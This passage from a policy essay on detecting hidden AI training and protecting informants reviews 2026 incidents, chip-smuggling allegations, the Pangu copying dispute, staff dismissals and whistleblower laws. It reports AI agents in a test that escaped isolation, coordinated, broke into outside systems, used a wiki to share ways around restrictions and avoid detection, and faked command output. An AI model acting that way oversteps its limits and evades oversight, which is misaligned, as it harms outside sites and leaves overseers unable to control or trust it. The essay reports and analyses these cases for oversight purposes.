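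Switching off the computers guarantees that no violation continues on them. At a rental price of two dollars per chip-hour, which Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, idling 10,000 chips costs about $480,000 a day, not counting lost customers. That is a large loss to impose because of an anonymous letter, but a small one if it prevents a dangerous model. A shutdown order for declared data centres doesn't stop training at a hidden one.

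The last step, a partial penalty for ambiguous evidence, is the hardest to justify. Baker and colleagues want it to deter a state from committing a large violation through many small, ambiguous ones. But it also falls on innocent companies with wasteful software or poor records. If an informant's word could be enough to trigger a penalty, a company's rivals would have a reason to supply informants.

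## What has happened to disclosures about AI developers

Public disclosures about AI developers have revealed break-ins by AI agents, a model that Huawei may have copied from a rival, and chips that smugglers may have taken into China. None has proved that anyone hid a training run. One reason is that the law rarely requires developers to declare their training. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. A developer that puts a model on the EU market must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model's training has passed, or will pass, 10^25 operations. None of the cases below depended on that rule.

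### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where developers store and share AI models. On 16 July 2026 it announced that someone had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, traced the attack to its own agents. An *agent* is an AI model that carries out a long task with software tools and little human direction. OpenAI had been testing tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

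The unauthorised activity happened during a test that OpenAI knew it was running, so this was not hidden training. Like a villager who falls ill after a leak, Hugging Face had evidence of the damage but could not see what had caused it. OpenAI had seen part of the cause without understanding it. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026), its security staff had investigated an outage that the agents caused, fixed the flaw and let the tests resume.

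*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by three advocates for AI whistleblowers, stresses that OpenAI disclosed the attack only after Hugging Face did. That order is correct, but it does not show that OpenAI concealed the attack, because OpenAI does not seem to have known that its agents were responsible until after Hugging Face's announcement.

### What the outside investigators could see

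OpenAI agreed to let in three investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of AI systems, and Redwood Research, another safety group. No authority sent inspectors. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. The two sides settled on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The investigators spent six days at the company's offices over three visits and spoke in depth with nine of its researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit.

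| Subject | What OpenAI provided | What the investigators lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' messages | More than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board | Messages that agents sent by other routes |
| Agents' reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts | Small parts of most transcripts |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents involved | The internal model that accounted for the other 95% |
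| Computer systems | Further data on request | Direct access |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July | Earlier message boards, and a later break-in at OpenAI itself |
| Publication | Freedom to describe the scope and terms | Control over other non-public details, which OpenAI could redact |

On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts found through a broader search. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Comparing one record with another is a good way to check an accused party's disclosure, although here both records came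 from OpenAI.

The agents could have tampered with the evidence. By 19 July they had gained administrator rights over the computers that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board a day later. More than 7% of the transcripts contained faked command output, all of it in small tests that were easy to spot. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had significantly altered the board, but could not rule it out. Nuclear inspectors have to consider tampering by the accused state's officials, and AI inspectors may also have to consider tampering by the model.

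The investigators also had too much to read. One person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read the 1,300 transcripts if each were a million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) long, and many were longer. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, even though copies of it had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and said they might not have noticed if it had lied.

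In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says the agreement left out OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs. The outsiders could therefore describe in detail what the agents had done, but could not say whether OpenAI had been careless. The chemical weapons treaty also lets an accused state protect its secrets, but the state cannot choose which questions inspectors investigate.

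Wijk and colleagues also admit that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since asked for more access, so that investigators can run the models involved and analyse their training data.

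### A wiki full of agents

Outsiders found another incident using only public data. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs a safety non-profit called Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, an AI researcher, were searching for signs of unauthorised agents. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* relays their account to Reuters that agents had made more than 15,000 edits since May to DseWiki, a German site for programmers, and turned some of its pages into a message board. The agents exchanged ways to complete tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and avoid detection. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, they made backups.

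Each clue pointing to OpenAI was fairly weak alone. About half of the usernames referred to the company, but anyone can register as "OpenAIResearcher". Much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but so do many other customers. People from OpenAI also visited the site afterwards, which suggests the company was interested in it. Together the clues made a reasonable case, and OpenAI confirmed it the day after Reuters published the story on 4 September.

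The researchers could read what the agents had posted, but only OpenAI had the records of the agents' private reasoning. Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* reports that the researchers thought those records would reveal much more about the agents' motives.

Accounts differ on how long OpenAI had known about the incident. Reuters reported that company officials had learned of it weeks earlier and kept quiet, and that some employees who wanted to investigate met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false. The researchers think the company found out in June, when visits from OpenAI's internet addresses appeared in the site's records. OpenAI said it had seen the incident as similar to examples of misbehaviour it had already published, and that it was "past time" to set standards for disclosing such incidents. Without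 a standard, a company can in good faith treat an incident as a research finding even if the website's owner considers it an attack.

Koch and the other advocates list later incidents involving an Australian Medicare site and American government websites. It is less clear that outsiders found these first, since KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI was by then reviewing its agents' activity and notifying the organisations affected.

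### Questions from Brussels

The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises developers of general-purpose models, is the first regulator known to have used binding powers over these incidents. Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself. Neither article allows officials to search a building.

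The office sent its first requests on 29 August. In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report that the office had judged the documents the two companies had volunteered to be insufficient. (Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had disclosed that one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.)

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, gave more detail in Lisbon in November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the earlier requests concerned outside testing and how companies monitor models after release. On 6 November the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an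 overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

A developer that has lost track of its agents can submit an incomplete report in good faith, unlike a state that hides a plant. Its employees may also know of nothing to disclose, so outsiders who find the agents' traces, like the researchers who found the wiki, could matter more than whistleblowers.

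The Commission's legal position is also uncertain. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market, and these models were still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the Act does not cover a model that stays inside its test environment, or most of what an inspector of secret training would want to see.

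The European Commission might open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to anonymous sources cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The investigations could lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. The Commission said it had so far sent only requests for information and was assessing the answers.

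### The allegations about Pangu

AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025) summarises a dispute over a model from the Chinese company Huawei. In July 2025 the research group HonestAGI compared Huawei's newly released Pangu Pro MoE with Qwen-2.5 14B, made by its competitor Alibaba. HonestAGI found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' internal numbers, and said that similar models usually correlate below 0.7. It concluded that Huawei had not trained Pangu independently. Huawei denied building Pangu on another company's model, and said that it had referred to open-source code, as is common in the industry.

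An anonymous writer who claimed to work at Huawei alleged that a team called the Small Model Lab had repeatedly taken competitors' finished models, first Qwen and later DeepSeek-V3, and presented them as Huawei's own. Meanwhile, the writer said, another team had struggled to train large models from scratch on Huawei's chips. The writer named teams and models, but had only heard from colleagues that the lab trained its copy on dirty data to remove signs of its origin.

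Anyone could repeat the comparison without Huawei's permission because Huawei had published the model. The strength of the 0.927 score as evidence depends on how often two independently trained models score that high, and "usually" below 0.7 means that some may score higher. The anonymous account is weaker corroboration than it seems, because its author could have read HonestAGI's analysis first. The names of internal teams would be better evidence if someone outside Huawei could confirm them.

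The allegation is almost the reverse of hidden training, since if it is true, Huawei did less training than it claimed. It would still matter to an inspectorate, because a developer that copies a finished model gets that model's abilities without the long computation that inspectors would be looking for. Low electricity use would therefore not prove that a developer had no powerful model.

No authority is publicly known to have inspected Huawei over the claim, and it is unclear which one would have. Qwen's licence allows reuse with attribution, so even proven copying might have breached only the licence.

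### Smuggled chips

The allegations most similar to a report of a hidden data centre concern American export controls, which restrict the sale of the best AI chips to China. In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips to build its next model. According to its unnamed sources, smugglers installed the chips in data centres in countries where the sale was legal, waited for the suppliers' inspection, then took the servers apart and shipped the parts to China.

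Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such sites and had received no tips about them. It said the scheme seemed far-fetched but that it would pursue any tip. DeepSeek's papers describe training earlier models on the H800, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to fit the export rules of the time, but the claim concerns a later model. American officials cannot search a data centre in China without China's consent, and no public inspection has settled the matter. If the report is accurate, the inspections found nothing wrong because they took place before the violation.

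The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, got further. Megaspeed, a major customer of Nvidia, was accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, but said it had complied with American export rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating the company for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the department handed the case to the Justice Department in late 2025. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

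On 23 November 2026, after weeks of press coverage and criticism in Congress, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell to it. The listing does not mean a court found smuggling, and no public account mentions American officials inspecting Megaspeed's sites.

Even an accurate report about restricted chips may describe something legal. Until a new rule on 16 November 2026, a loophole let Chinese developers rent them in data centres abroad. An engineer who saw a Chinese company train a model in Malaysia on chips it was not allowed to buy might therefore have had no violation to report.

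The clearest example of a report that led officials to search premises comes from Singapore. In February 2025, police and customs officers there raided 22 locations and arrested nine people. The law minister, K. Shanmugam, said that the investigation had begun with an anonymous tip. Prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging false statements about who would use servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. They did not allege that anyone had trained a model on the servers, although some press reports linked the case to DeepSeek. The police needed only a suspected fraud under Singapore's own law, which is much easier to act on than a suspected treaty breach.

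### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR. The three had been warning about new model designs that would make a model's reasoning harder for people to read, and none of them has alleged a hidden training run.

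Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, gives the fullest account. On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. In September its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. They found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher. Greenblatt was one of the three people who had investigated the Hugging Face attack.

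OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. They denied that the firings had anything to do with raising concerns. The company has not published its evidence.

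The researchers deny sharing confidential information. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it. Wang says the company told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. Greenblatt denies having leaked anything to The Information.

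Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. Both accounts could also be partly true, since an employee can break a rule about messaging apps while honestly doing the job, and a company may enforce such a rule more strictly against its critics. OpenAI said that Signal was not an approved channel but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Disappearing messages made the dispute harder to resolve because they destroy the record that could show a source had said nothing improper, though they also protect the source if someone seizes a phone.

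The firings may discourage other employees from speaking to outsiders, whoever is right about them. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. Wang said she worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both have an interest in saying this, and nobody has surveyed the staff. But the METR investigation depended on OpenAI's researchers answering questions freely, and one of the people who arranged that cooperation has since lost his job.

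The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut METR off. This had not happened by late October, when OpenAI said that it had run a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of its findings. Anthropic has promised METR staff access similar to an employee's, but told its own employees not to share details of its *model architectures*, the models' internal designs. The disputed leak at OpenAI concerned the same kind of information. Companies have a commercial reason to protect this information, but it would also reveal changes that make models harder to monitor.

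### What the law gives an informant

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Whom it covers | What an authority could do with a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers' employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | Applied together since August 2026 | Workers, former workers, contractors and suppliers' staff | The AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model and impose fines |
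| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending in Congress | Current and former employees and contractors | It would protect the informant but add no power to inspect |
| US Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Proposed in 2025 | People who report chip smuggling | The Commerce Department could investigate and pay a reward |

California's SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It protects reports about violations of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group of people it covers and weakened the safeguards critics wanted. That group excludes the electricians and purchasing clerks who would be most likely to notice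 a hidden data centre. The state's general whistleblower law covers them, but only if they reasonably believe someone has broken a law.

The three OpenAI researchers might have counted as covered employees under SB 53, since safety was their job. But the law only protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It would not cover conversations with METR, though it might cover internal warnings. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Meeting that demanding standard would force a company to produce evidence that OpenAI has so far kept private.

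The EU directive is broader. It covers people who had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true, even if it turns out to be wrong. If they suffer retaliation, the employer has to justify its action. The AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. But the protection works through EU countries' national laws, and may do little for an engineer in San Francisco. When Virkkunen explained how the Commission had heard about incidents, she mentioned the companies' own reports and the press, but no whistleblowers.

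American federal law has a larger gap. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a letter that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed in 2024. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

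The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would narrow this gap by also covering reports that a company failed to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double back pay. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

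A reward for reporting smuggled chips seems more practical than one for reporting a secret weapons programme, because fines on companies that break export law can pay for it. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would give informants 10 to 30% of the fines, the same range as the SEC's programme. The bill does not appear to have become law, and Lau and colleagues do not name it among the chip bills that lawmakers were trying in November to attach to the annual defence bill.

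None of these measures would let an official inspect a data centre because an employee had reported a secret training run. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes senators' talks in September about a measure that would come closer, by letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. President Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and many of them want more oversight of the industry, but on their own they will be well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto.
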